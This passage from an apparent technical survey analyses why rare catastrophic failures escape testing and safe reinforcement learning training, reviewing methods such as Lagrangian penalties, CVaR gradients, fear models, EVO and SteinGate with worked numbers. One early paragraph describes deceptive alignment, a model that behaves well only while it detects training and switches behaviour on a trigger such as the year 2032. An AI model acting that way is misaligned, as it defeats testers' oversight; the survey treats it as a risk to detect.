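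The more likely a search is to find a flaw that exists, the more it should reassure a developer when it finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the system has a serious flaw. If the search would find 99 per cent of such flaws, finding none reduces the chance to about 1 per cent. If it would find only half, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and if it can't reach the flaw, the chance stays at 50 per cent. The developer can measure the success rate by running the search on systems with known flaws, as Uesato and colleagues in effect did, but the measured rate applies to the new system only if its flaws are similar.

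The survey also describes coverage measures, which assess how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possible conditions. One measure uses the largest region that contains no test. Another rule stops testing when new tests hardly increase the coverage, though slow growth can also mean that the search is stuck. These measures can show that large areas are untested, but they bound the failure probability only if every failure region is too large to fit in the remaining gaps. They become impractical as the number of variables grows. A grid with only ten values for each of the twelve numbers that describe a racing track has a trillion points.

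### Finding failures or estimating their probability

Some failures may exist that no practical search could find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen number, but the probability of that number is easy to estimate. If we treat the output as random, it is about one in 10⁷⁷.

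Importance sampling over inputs doesn't solve this problem, because it needs examples of the failure and is therefore at least as hard as the search. Wu and Hilton recombine internal activations to get estimates that don't depend on finding such inputs. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, where both of them work, has the same aim.

Even a probability of one in 10⁷⁷ may be worth estimating because, as Wu and Hilton point out, an input that is very rare in testing may be common in use, especially if someone chooses it deliberately. Their most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model checks for signs that it is still in training and behaves well only while it is. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester can write that date in a prompt, but the model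 may rely on evidence that the tester can't imitate.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a distribution wide enough to give nonzero probability to any input the model might receive in use. They would define catastrophe so strictly that a model couldn't cause one by accident. Any probability above zero would then be a warning, even if no one could produce an example.

The available methods fall far short of what the proposal needs. Even on Wu and Hilton's small models, importance sampling, which relies on search, was more accurate than the methods based on activations. The centre has since adopted a narrower goal. *ARC progress update* (2025) reports that the centre has reorganised its work around outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output.

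There is also a practical objection to preferring estimates, which is that an estimate of one in 100,000 doesn't show a developer what to repair. A developer with a recorded failure can replay it, look for the cause, add it to the training data and check that the new version passes. Wu and Hilton reply that training could reduce the estimate directly, if the estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, the familiar method of finding failures and training on them. With estimates from activations, it would be a new way to make failures rarer, but their experiments covered only estimation.

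A repair also achieves little if it fixes only the failure that the tester found. If each of the median humanoid's 545 or more dangerous poses always led to a fall, learning to handle only one of them would reduce its rate of falls by at most about 0.2 per cent. But a repair can prevent many other failures. For the driving task, Uesato and colleagues trained the car on tracks with sharper turns than it would meet in the test, and its failure probability on the ordinary tracks fell roughly twentyfold. They had to estimate the failure probability with and without the harder tracks to see this improvement, because finding or avoiding one more crash would not have revealed it.

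## How a rare disaster drops out of the training signal

The methods described so far estimate the cost of a finished policy. During training, the algorithm estimates cost from a batch of recent episodes, adjusts the policy and collects a new batch. A disaster that doesn't occur in the batch has no influence on the adjustment, so the policy can become more likely to cause it while measured costs stay within budget.

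### A price on cost

Many algorithms for constrained problems replace the limit with a price. They adjust the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] - d\big) ,$$

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of constraint violation. After each batch, the algorithm changes the price by

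$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\big) ,$$

where Ĉ is the average cost in the batch and η is a step size.

Suppose the robot trains on batches of 10,000 episodes, with η = 0.01 and λ starting at 1. After a clean batch, Ĉ is 5 and λ falls by 0.05. After a batch with one disaster, Ĉ is about 105 and λ rises by 0.95. In a typical run of ten updates, λ falls from 1 to 0.55 over nine clean batches, then rises to 1.5 after a disaster in the tenth. Plain sampling is unbiased, so if the policy doesn't change, λ rises by 0.05 per update on average and does respond to the disaster in the long run. A short run may end before that happens. If λ starts at zero, it stays there until the first disaster, and 37 per cent of runs of ten updates contain none.

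Even a large multiplier λ does little to prevent disasters when the batch contains none. The algorithm multiplies λ by the cost gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy would raise the cost, and it estimates that gradient by comparing high-cost episodes with low-cost ones. If every episode cost 5, the estimated gradient is zero. If ordinary costs vary a little, a λ raised by an earlier disaster makes the robot reduce these ordinary costs, which may have nothing to do with the gusts.

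Now suppose the robot can earn more by working outdoors, where the gusts blow. In nine batches out of ten, the reward pushes the policy towards going outdoors more often and the cost doesn't push against it. In the tenth, a single episode pushes the policy very strongly away from going outdoors, and from everything else the robot did in that episode. Many training procedures cap the size of each update to keep learning stable, and under such a cap the one update away from going outdoors can't make up for the nine towards it.

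### Smoothing the price

Researchers have mostly worked on a different fault of the multiplier, its oscillation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a broadly recognised problem, even for algorithms with a single multiplier. The multiplier reacts to cost with a delay, so it often keeps rising after the policy has become cautious and keeps falling after the policy has become dangerous again.

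*Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the penalty weight, or Lagrange multiplier, with a feedback controller, much as a thermostat adjusts heating. The ordinary update is integral control, which keeps a running total of past violations. The paper adds a proportional term, which depends only on the latest batch and so reacts at once. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller that includes the earlier rules as special cases.

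Peng and colleagues also found that the running total overshoots when a chance constraint is tight. Suppose the policy must be safe in 99.9 per cent of episodes, and an early version is safe in only half. One update adds 0.499 to the total. Once the policy is perfectly safe, each update subtracts only 0.001, so undoing that addition takes 499 updates. In the meantime the policy is far too cautious. To prevent this, they stop adding to the total, or add more slowly, when the violation is large. They report that this method met the constraint and earned the highest reward in a simulated car-following task with limits of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent on the failure probability.

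For a rare disaster, however, the slow fall is useful, because the Lagrange multiplier has to stay high through many clean batches. Peng and colleagues designed their remedy for frequent violations of a chance constraint. If it were applied to the robot's expected cost and ignored violations above, say, 50, the total would leave out every batch with a disaster and count every clean one, so it could only push the multiplier down. The proportional term would raise the multiplier for the one batch that contains the disaster and drop it in the next. All these controllers respond to the measured cost, which is 5 in nine batches out of ten.

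### The gradient of a chance constraint

To train against a chance constraint, the algorithm needs to know how a change in the policy's parameters θ would change the probability of staying safe. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived an explicit formula:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{P}(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, G \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big] ,$$

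where G is 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise. The term ∇ log π is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Each safe episode therefore reinforces its own actions, and an unsafe episode contributes nothing.

Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so without the factor G the sum would average exactly zero. The formula is therefore equal to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-G) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big] .$$

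The whole gradient comes from the unsafe episodes, and its size is proportional to their probability. For the robot, this makes it about 100,000 times smaller than a gradient that every episode contributes to.

The two forms have the same average but behave very differently in a sample. Suppose the sum is about as large in unsafe episodes as in safe ones and points the same way in all the unsafe ones. With the first form, every safe episode adds noise, which hides the signal until the batch has about 1/p² episodes, or ten billion for the robot. The second form needs only about 1/p episodes, or 100,000. Subtracting the constant 1 from G turns the first form into the second, so an algorithm should always do it. But if a batch has no unsafe episodes, the subtraction only replaces a meaningless gradient estimate with one that is exactly zero.

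In their later paper, Chen and colleagues reduce the noise with a critic, a second network that estimates the probability of staying safe from the current state and action onwards. An episode that turns unsafe at step 50 then still contributes through its first 49 steps. But if the critic is trained only on safe episodes, it will learn that this probability is 1 everywhere, and the gradient estimate will be noise again. They also prove that, in the long run, their training method meets the chance constraint on average over all the policies it passes through, so the final policy may still break the limit. The proof assumes that the algorithm nearly optimises the policy after every change in the constraint's weight, but in their experiments it takes a single step.

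Peng and colleagues use a different gradient, replacing the yes-or-no test of safety with a smooth function of how far each state is from the unsafe region. An episode with a near miss then produces a gradient even though nothing went wrong. This requires a differentiable model of the system and a distance that shrinks before the disaster, as the gap between two cars does before a collision. The robot example has no such distance because the gust comes without warning.

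### The worst share of the batch

A CVaR constraint concentrates on bad episodes, so one might expect its gradient to do better. The standard estimate from a batch of N episodes, written for costs, is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\, C_i \ge \hat\nu} (C_i - \hat\nu) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}) ,$$

where ν̂ is the cost that marks off the worst share α of the batch. The other episodes don't appear in the sum. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 episodes, the algorithm learns from 1,000 of them and discards 9,000. In a clean batch, ν̂ is 5 and every cost is 5, so every term is zero. In a batch with one disaster, that episode has a coefficient of about 1,000 and the rest still have zero.

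Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, show that discarding the better episodes can stop learning altogether. They call the effect blindness to success. Suppose that a share β of the policy's episodes all end with the same worst return, and that β is larger than α. The worst share α of a batch then usually consists entirely of identical episodes, and the gradient is zero. The policy doesn't change, so the next batch looks the same. They prove that the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

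$$n\, e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2} .$$

With batches of 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escaping within a million steps is below one in ten million.

Their example is a maze in which the agent gains 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path passes a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard charges a random fee that averages 32 points. The short path has the best average return, and the long path has the best CVaR at α = 0.05. When trained with the standard method, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch. These long-path episodes were never among the worst 5 per cent, so the algorithm never learned from them. In most batches, the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the target and all had a return of −32.

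Greenberg and colleagues propose an algorithm called CeSoR, which makes two changes. Over the first 80 per cent of training, it gradually narrows the episodes it learns from, starting with all of them and ending with the worst share α. It also uses the cross-entropy method to sample difficult conditions more often, and corrects for this with importance weights. A fifth of each batch still comes from the natural distribution of conditions, in case different conditions become difficult as the policy changes.

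In the maze, CeSoR learned the long path. Training with only the sampler had the same blindness as the standard method, and training with only the gradual narrowing settled on the short path. In a driving game, the agent followed a car that could brake hard without warning. The probability of hard braking was 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so it happened in about 4 per cent of episodes. CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost at α = 0.01 by 28 per cent compared with the other methods and avoided the rare accidents of an agent trained on the average return.

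These events are thousands of times more common than the robot's disaster, and CeSoR would need changes to handle anything that rare. To keep training stable, it limits importance weights to between 0.2 and 5. A gust sampled once in 100 episodes should have a weight of 0.001, but the lower limit would raise it to 0.2, so each disaster would count 200 times too much and the policy would become too cautious. The upper limit makes the policy too bold when the sampler has made a disaster much less common than it naturally is, because it shrinks that disaster's weight.

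### Learning which conditions to oversample

*OFFER* (off-environment reinforcement learning; Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) also trains the policy and the proposal distribution together, but its objective is the expected return. The designer supplies a simulator and a list of conditions the simulator can control, such as wind speed or friction, but doesn't need to know which of them matter. This removes one of Frank and colleagues' assumptions.

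Each round has two steps:

1. Run an episode under the proposal, estimate the policy gradient from it, multiply the estimate by the episode's importance weight and adjust the policy.
2. Adjust the proposal to reduce the variance of that weighted gradient.

The first step keeps the gradient unbiased, so the policy is optimised for the natural conditions even though it trains under altered ones. The second step steers the simulator towards the conditions that contribute most to the gradient, including rare ones with large penalties. Rare and ordinary episodes can produce gradients of very different sizes, so OFFER also sets a separate step size for each parameter.

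Ciosek and Whiteson tested the effect of rare, heavily penalized events on training with the mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In one episode out of 100, the landscape shifted, which changed when the car should go forwards, and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. They averaged the results over 48 runs. Ordinary training barely reduced the average penalty. The car learned to handle normal episodes, but these hardly affected the average, even though they made up almost all the training data.

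OFFER raised the rate of rare episodes from 1 per cent to about 80 per cent when the car could tell which kind of episode it was in, and to about 90 per cent when it couldn't. These rates are sensible, because rare episodes would account for 91 per cent of the expected penalty if they were otherwise like normal ones. When the car couldn't tell the episodes apart, OFFER soon caught up on normal episodes too, because what the car learned on rare episodes carried over. OFFER also did better than ordinary training when there were four controllable conditions, two of which had to coincide to cause the rare event. It also taught a simulated robot arm to avoid a wall that was usually far away but occasionally close, which ordinary training failed to do.

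The policy provably converges to a local optimum if, among other conditions, the proposal gives every possible event some probability. A poor proposal only slows convergence, but for the robot with an undiscovered sensor fault, that could mean waiting a billion episodes.

Learning the proposal has the same difficulty. Each sampled episode pushes the proposal towards producing more episodes like it, in proportion to the square of its contribution to the gradient. Until a rare event occurs, every push favours ordinary episodes. Even the natural rate would produce a rare event every 100 episodes in the mountain car task, but only every 100,000 in the robot task. A designer can shorten the wait by starting with a proposal that makes every condition suspected of causing disaster common.

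### Failures that leave the data

After an agent encounters a disaster in training and learns to avoid it, it stops producing examples of it. Many algorithms learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience in which new episodes replace old ones, so the disasters eventually drop out. The networks that predict reward and cost keep changing, and they may stop predicting that the disaster is bad because the data no longer contains examples to correct them.

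*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a game in which a player moves left or right on a hill. The reward rises with height, but a player who goes too far right falls off. A deep Q-network, a neural network that predicts the future reward of each action, quickly learned to stay on the hill. With further training, it switched to always moving right and fell off again. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the same kind of network eventually failed at a constant rate.

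Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. They store the states that led up to each catastrophe in a danger buffer and never delete them. Half of the fear model's training examples come from this buffer and half from a buffer of safe states. The agent loses reward in proportion to this predicted probability. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. The fear model also increased reward in the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest. It reduced catastrophes in Asteroids but left their rate about the same in Seaquest.

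Lipton and colleagues found that keeping disasters in the data wasn't enough. Replaying catastrophic states more often without a fear model did no better than the original network. They think the agent needs a warning zone around the catastrophe. With a zone of five steps, the pole-balancing agent sometimes got its warning too late to recover, so they widened it to 20 steps.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether forgetting was the cause. The agent played Pong, and moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe. A separate program blocked and penalized each attempt, so the researchers could count attempts without letting any catastrophe happen. After the agent had mastered the game, they varied whether it kept learning and whether it sampled actions from its policy or always took the most likely one.

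| Choice of action | Still learning? | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Most likely | Yes | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random | No | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most likely | No | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness from the agent's action choices didn't help prevent catastrophic attempts while it was still learning, but stopping the learning did. During continued training, the network's probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. This is good evidence that the attempts came from changes in the network rather than from random action choices. An agent can therefore be safe at one checkpoint and dangerous at the next, even if its task stays the same.

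When failures are rare, it also takes longer to label enough examples to train the program that blocks them. At first, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in every 166 observations, and a person could label enough examples in four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about once in every 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate that labelling the same number of catastrophic examples would then take 110 days.

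Storing failures separately has become common. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) recommends it because unsafe samples are few and a network easily forgets them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) does the same because its safety predictor would otherwise adapt to the current stage of training and forget earlier ways of failing. But *Learning to be Safe* (2020) reports that a smaller buffer of recent experience seemed to give better estimates of failure probability. Old failures came from old policies, which may have failed in situations the current policy handles well.

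The two findings are compatible because a network can keep recognizing a danger even if its estimate of the probability is wrong. If half of its training examples are dangerous, it will give a score of about one half to a state of average danger. If the average disaster probability is one in 100,000, that score is 50,000 times too high. The score may still work as a penalty that keeps the agent away from danger, but a designer has to convert it back to the original scale before using it as a probability in a constraint.

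### Choosing among tested policies

Developers usually save several policies during training and test them to choose one, instead of keeping the last. Greenberg and colleagues, for example, ran validation episodes after every tenth training step and kept the policy with the best score. A calculation shows that this choice can favour a dangerous policy even when every test is unbiased.

Suppose ten candidate policies take a shortcut that earns more reward but ends in disaster once in 10,000 episodes, while the other candidates take a safe route. The costs and the budget are the same as for the robot. The developer tests each candidate on 10,000 episodes and picks the one within budget that has the highest reward.

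One disaster puts a test far over budget, so a shortcut policy passes only if its test is clean, which at this disaster rate has a probability of about 0.368. The test therefore rejects most shortcut policies. But the developer ends up with one unless all ten fail, and the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.368)^{10} \approx 0.99 .$$

The true expected cost of the chosen policy is then about 105, ten times the budget, but its measured cost is 5. Adding more safe candidates doesn't help, because they all earn less than the shortcut policies. The developer picks a shortcut policy 37 per cent of the time when there is one among the candidates, 60 per cent when there are two, and 90 per cent when there are five.

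The calculation assumes that every shortcut policy earns more than every safe one and that the tests are independent. Independence makes the developer more likely to choose a shortcut policy. If all the candidates faced the same 10,000 sets of conditions and the same conditions caused disaster for every shortcut policy, either all ten would pass or none would, and the developer would choose a shortcut policy only 37 per cent of the time. Real candidates often come from a single training run and resemble one another, so the figure would probably lie between 37 per cent and the result for independent tests.

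Testing the chosen policy again on fresh episodes helps only if the developer limits the number of retries. The selection doesn't affect this second test, which a shortcut policy passes 37 per cent of the time. If the developer falls back on a safe policy after a failure, the chance of ending up with a shortcut policy drops to about 36 per cent. But if the developer keeps testing the next-best candidate on fresh episodes until one passes, the chance is 77 per cent, because only one of the ten has to pass both tests.

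Longer tests work better. For a 5 per cent chance that any of the ten shortcut policies passes, the developer needs about 53,000 episodes per candidate, compared with 30,000 for a single policy. The required number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so correcting for selection among ten adds fewer episodes than detecting the disaster already requires.

Tightening the budget doesn't help in this example. A shortcut policy with no disaster in its test has a measured cost of 5, the same as a safe policy, so any budget that rejects one rejects the other. A tighter budget would help if the shortcut also made ordinary episodes slightly more costly. If the cost included near misses and the shortcut's ordinary episodes had a cost of 7 instead of 5, a budget of 6 would reject all ten shortcut policies even if no disaster occurred in the tests.

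## Algorithms that constrain a fitted cost tail, and what tests of them find

A training algorithm can't learn about disasters directly from a batch that contains none, but the batch usually includes episodes with moderately high costs. Some recent algorithms fit a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to those costs during training and constrain the fitted tail instead of the sampled one.

### Extreme Value policy Optimization

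Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call their algorithm EVO. It starts from a chance constraint, rewritten as a limit on a quantile: the cost that a chosen share of episodes stay at or below must be at most d. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and calculate the average episode cost, m.
2. Subtract m from every cost above it and fit a GPD to these excesses by maximum likelihood, adding costs stored from earlier policies.
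3. Find the margin that a share φ of the excesses stay below, according to the fitted curve.
4. Give samples with extreme rewards or costs priority when replaying stored experience.
5. Change the policy slightly to raise the reward, subject to

$$m + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\Big[(1-\varphi)^{-\xi} - 1\Big] \le d .$$

Suppose the average cost is 15, half the episodes cost more than that, and the fit gives σ = 10 and ξ = 0.2. With φ = 0.5, the margin is 7.4 and the left-hand side is 22.4, which meets a budget of 25. Under the fit, three-quarters of the episodes then cost no more than 22.4. Raising φ to 0.9 covers 95 per cent of the episodes, but the left-hand side rises to 44, which is over the budget. Covering all but one episode in 100,000 requires φ = 0.99998, which raises the left-hand side to about 400.

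EVO adjusts φ during training based only on the average cost. It raises φ when the average is above the budget and lowers it, to no less than zero, when the average is below. For the robot, nine out of ten batches of 10,000 episodes have an average cost of 5 against a budget of 10, so φ falls towards zero and the margin disappears, leaving the ordinary expected-cost constraint. The fitted tail affects the size of the margin for a given φ, but doesn't determine whether there is one.

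The replay priority also favors extreme costs only weakly. A sample's priority is the sum of its positions on two fitted curves, one for reward and one for cost, and each position lies between 0 and 1. At equal reward, an extreme cost is therefore replayed at most twice as often as an excess in the middle of the cost curve.

Gao and colleagues prove that the new policy meets the budget if the margin is at least as large as a certain bound on how much one update can raise the expected cost. They call this a zero-violation guarantee, but it covers only the expected cost, so a robot with one disaster in 200,000 episodes and an expected cost of 10 satisfies it. The proof also uses the true expected cost of the current policy, which training can only estimate.

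### A threshold at the average cost

The theorem behind the GPD holds in the limit as the threshold approaches the highest possible cost. EVO sets the threshold at the average cost, so up to about half of all episodes count as the tail. The fit then mainly describes episodes that cost slightly more than average.

Suppose episode costs are normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. Fitting a GPD to the excesses above 20 by matching their mean and variance gives ξ = −0.38 and σ = 5.5, which implies that no episode can cost more than 34.6. About one episode in 570 does. Maximum likelihood would give different figures, but they would also be wrong because the upper half of a normal distribution doesn't have the shape of a GPD.

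A lower threshold does supply more excesses, which matters for EVO because its samples are small. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to as few as 10 samples and used 20 in their main comparison. Even if all 20 were excesses from an exact GPD with ξ = 0.3, the standard error of ξ would be 0.29, so the data would be compatible with anything from a bounded tail to one so heavy that its mean is barely finite. A threshold high enough for the theorem to apply would leave one or two excesses in a sample that small.

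Gao and colleagues checked the fit by measuring the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves, and found that the GPD fitted better than a normal distribution. This is a weak check on the tail, where probabilities are so small that even a tiny gap can be large by comparison. They acknowledge that the GPD may fit badly when extreme costs differ little from ordinary ones, because the theorem needs a high threshold, and suggest first stretching the costs with a nonlinear transformation.

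The EVO paper also proves that EVO's quantile estimate has lower variance than quantile regression, which estimates the quantile directly from all the costs. The proof counts only the error among the excesses and treats the share of episodes above the threshold as known. Including the error in that share makes the variance exactly equal to that of quantile regression. A fitted curve can still reduce variance by assuming a shape for the tail, but the proof doesn't use that assumption.

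### Multiplying old costs by an action ratio

Extreme samples become rarer as the policy improves, so EVO reuses costs from earlier policies. It corrects each one by

$$C' = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\, C ,$$

where π₀ is the old policy and π the current one. The ratio is an importance weight, but importance sampling uses the weight to change how much a sample counts. EVO uses it to change the cost itself. For a single decision this preserves the average, but it can badly distort the tail.

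Suppose a risky action costs 100 and a safe one costs nothing. The old policy took the risky action half the time, and the new one takes it 5 per cent of the time. The ratio for the risky action is 0.1, so half the corrected samples have a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of 0. The average over all the samples is 5, which is right for the new policy. But the new policy incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of 20, and no corrected cost is above 10. If the new policy instead raised the risky action's probability from 5 per cent to half, the ratio would be 10 and the corrected data would contain costs of 1,000, which never occur. Even if every episode cost 5, varying ratios would spread the corrected costs and create a tail.

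The standard remedy is to leave each cost unchanged and multiply its term in the log-likelihood by the weight. With a weight of 0.1, a cost of 100 stays 100 but counts as a tenth of a sample.

The distortion is small when the old policy is recent. EVO limits each update to a KL divergence of 0.01, so the ratio between successive policies is typically within about 14 per cent of 1. But the ratio for one action can't correct for a whole episode, which can last 1,000 actions. The full correction is the product of the ratios for every action, and its second moment would be about 500 million for 1,000 actions with a divergence of 0.01 at each.

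### Results with EVO

Gao and colleagues tested EVO on eight tasks. In four of them a simulated robot navigates among hazards or within boundaries, and in the other four it runs under a speed limit. Each run had 10 million steps, with at most 1,000 per episode and a budget of 25, and they repeated every experiment with six random seeds. The main competitors were:

- constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost and supplies EVO's update step;
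- WCSAC, which models the cost as a bell curve and constrains its CVaR;
- Sauté and Simmer, which tell the agent how much of its budget remains.

Gao and colleagues report that EVO reached the budget quickly and then had no constraint violations. Their evidence is curves of average cost, which can stay below the budget of 25 while individual episodes exceed it. They don't report how many episodes went over budget. They do report a score that divides average return by violation rate, rescaled so that the five algorithms' scores add up to 1. EVO scored highest on seven tasks and came a close second to Sauté on the eighth, but readers can't recover the violation rate from the score.

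EVO still met the budget when a constant quantile replaced the fitted margin, but it earned less reward. It also met the budget on one task with only 10 samples per fit. An estimate of ξ from 10 samples is very unreliable, so this result suggests that an adjustable margin matters more than an accurate tail fit.

In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) reran EVO from its public code on the four navigation tasks to compare it with their own algorithm, also called SteinGate. Each entry gives the share of episodes within budget over the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes.

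| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8%, 19.2 | 98.8%, 3.7 | 98.7%, 9.8 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5%, 47.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 99.2%, 46.2 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7%, 22.9 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8%, 18.2 | 99.5%, 15.6 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

EVO kept nearly every episode within budget, a large improvement over CPO, but about 24 of the roughly 2,000 episodes in the last fifth of a PointGoal1 run (1.2 per cent) still went over. Its return on the two goal tasks was also a fifth or less of CPO's, although Gao and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Chemingui and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, and they may have used different settings from Gao and colleagues. Still, the low returns suggest that in practice EVO's margin shrinks slowly, if at all.

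### Other algorithms with a fitted tail

Davar and colleagues' algorithm, POTPG, uses the fitted tail as its objective, minimising the CVaR of total cost without a separate reward. To decide how to update the policy, it makes a small change to one parameter at a time, runs a new batch of episodes and compares the fitted CVaR before and after. Both batches use the same random seed and threshold, so that the difference reflects the policy change rather than luck.

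Davar and colleagues first tested POTPG on an artificial problem with a single parameter, in which the costs follow an exact GPD. Each batch had 2,000 episodes, and the objective was the average cost of the worst 0.2 per cent, or four episodes. Over 50 runs, POTPG approached the best parameter value faster than training on the average of those four did, and its advantage grew as the tail got heavier. They note that this is the ideal case, because the GPD is exactly right at every threshold.

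Their financial application is hedging an option, where a trader repeatedly adjusts a holding to offset possible losses on the contract. Finance suits the method better than robotics in one respect, since market losses vary smoothly from small to very large. But with the nudging, a policy network with 5,000 parameters would need about 10 million episodes for a single update at that batch size.

EVAC, an earlier algorithm by NS and colleagues, applies extreme value theory to the critic, the network that predicts future returns. According to Gao and colleagues, EVAC is meant to reduce the variance of extreme returns so that the agent avoids risk better. It doesn't impose a budget on cost.

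### Comparing costs with a safe reference

SteinGate measures how far recent costs depart from a reference distribution of acceptable costs, specified by the designer, rather than fitting a tail. It divides each episode's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. On this scale, the reference consists of a share of episodes at 0, a share at 1 and a smooth curve in between.

The measured distance adds up any shortfall in episodes at 0, any excess at 1 and a discrepancy for the costs in between. That last part uses a method named after the statistician Charles Stein. If c comes from a reference density p, then for any suitable smooth function f,

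$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f'(c) + f(c)\,\frac{d}{dc}\log p(c)\Big] = 0 .$$

If the average over the observed costs is far from zero for some f, the costs probably don't come from p. The calculation needs a formula for the reference distribution but only a sample of costs from the policy.

The algorithm turns the distance D into an upper limit on risk,

$$U = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h(C)] + \lambda D ,$$

where h converts the clipped cost into a risk score between 0 and 1. If U is below a chosen tolerance, the next update raises reward. Otherwise the update only reduces cost and ignores reward. This λ sets how cautious the test is, so it differs from a Lagrange multiplier, which trades reward against cost within one update.

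Chemingui and colleagues clip the costs deliberately because they consider how far an episode exceeds its budget less important than whether it does. In the robot example, SteinGate therefore treats a disaster costing 1,000,000 the same as an episode costing 10. The disaster can add at most 0.00001 to the average risk score, however much it costs. Chance constraints have the same weakness.

The limit also depends on the sample. Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. In their experiments with 8, 16 and 32 costs per round, average cost stayed within budget, but with 32 costs the bound allows an error of about 0.55 in the shares of episodes at 0 and 1. Reducing the allowed error to 0.01 would take about 96,000 episodes. They also guarantee that each update keeps the risk within the tolerance,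 but this requires λ to grow without limit as the costs approach the reference, unless the updates shrink too.

Three different reference curves gave similar costs on PointGoal1, the only task where the reference was varied, but the most cautious curve gave a lower return. If no useful policy can match the reference, the algorithm stays in its cost-reducing mode, so the designer can at least tell that something is wrong.

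### Disagreement among cost models

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that a cost prediction may rest on little data. It trains five networks to predict the future cost of each action. The networks start from different random values, and each skips a random fifth of the samples at every update. Their predictions should differ more where the training data are thin, and BCPPO penalises actions on which they disagree.

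The penalty comes from a formula that Louis Bachelier published in 1900 for pricing options. Hou and colleagues show that it reduces to the standard deviation of the five predictions times a constant, which is about 0.014 at their default settings. The penalty therefore doesn't estimate the probability of disaster or the cost tail, and they say it offers no safety guarantee.

They tested the central assumption by removing one region of the training data, retraining the networks and checking whether disagreement singled out that region. It did so better than when they removed the same amount of data at random. This is good evidence that disagreement reflects missing data, but much weaker evidence that it reflects danger, since networks can agree on a wrong answer. The robot's gust, for example, strikes in ordinary, well-sampled states, where five networks trained only on costs of 5 will all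 predict the same low cost.

The penalty also has an effect only while the Lagrange multiplier is above zero, because the multiplier scales the whole cost term. A robot that has recorded only clean batches is within budget, so its multiplier falls to zero and the penalty disappears. On one of the five test tasks, the multiplier was positive in only 0.1 per cent of logged updates.

Hou and colleagues compared seven algorithms, including BCPPO, on five tasks with five seeds each. They replaced the tasks' own costs with a small cost for every action and an occasional larger one when the robot's sensor readings went beyond a threshold. No competitor had both a higher average return and a lower tail cost than BCPPO on any task. In 13 of 30 comparisons, BCPPO was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. In the other 17, it was better on one measure and worse on the other, and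 on one running task its return was 773, compared with 3,498 for a standard method. BCPPO was better on both measures with 95 per cent confidence in only three comparisons.

Each policy ran for 20 test episodes, so the tail, defined as the worst 5 per cent, was the single worst episode. Even by this crude measure, 18 of the 175 policies met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail.

### Worst-decile costs of standard algorithms

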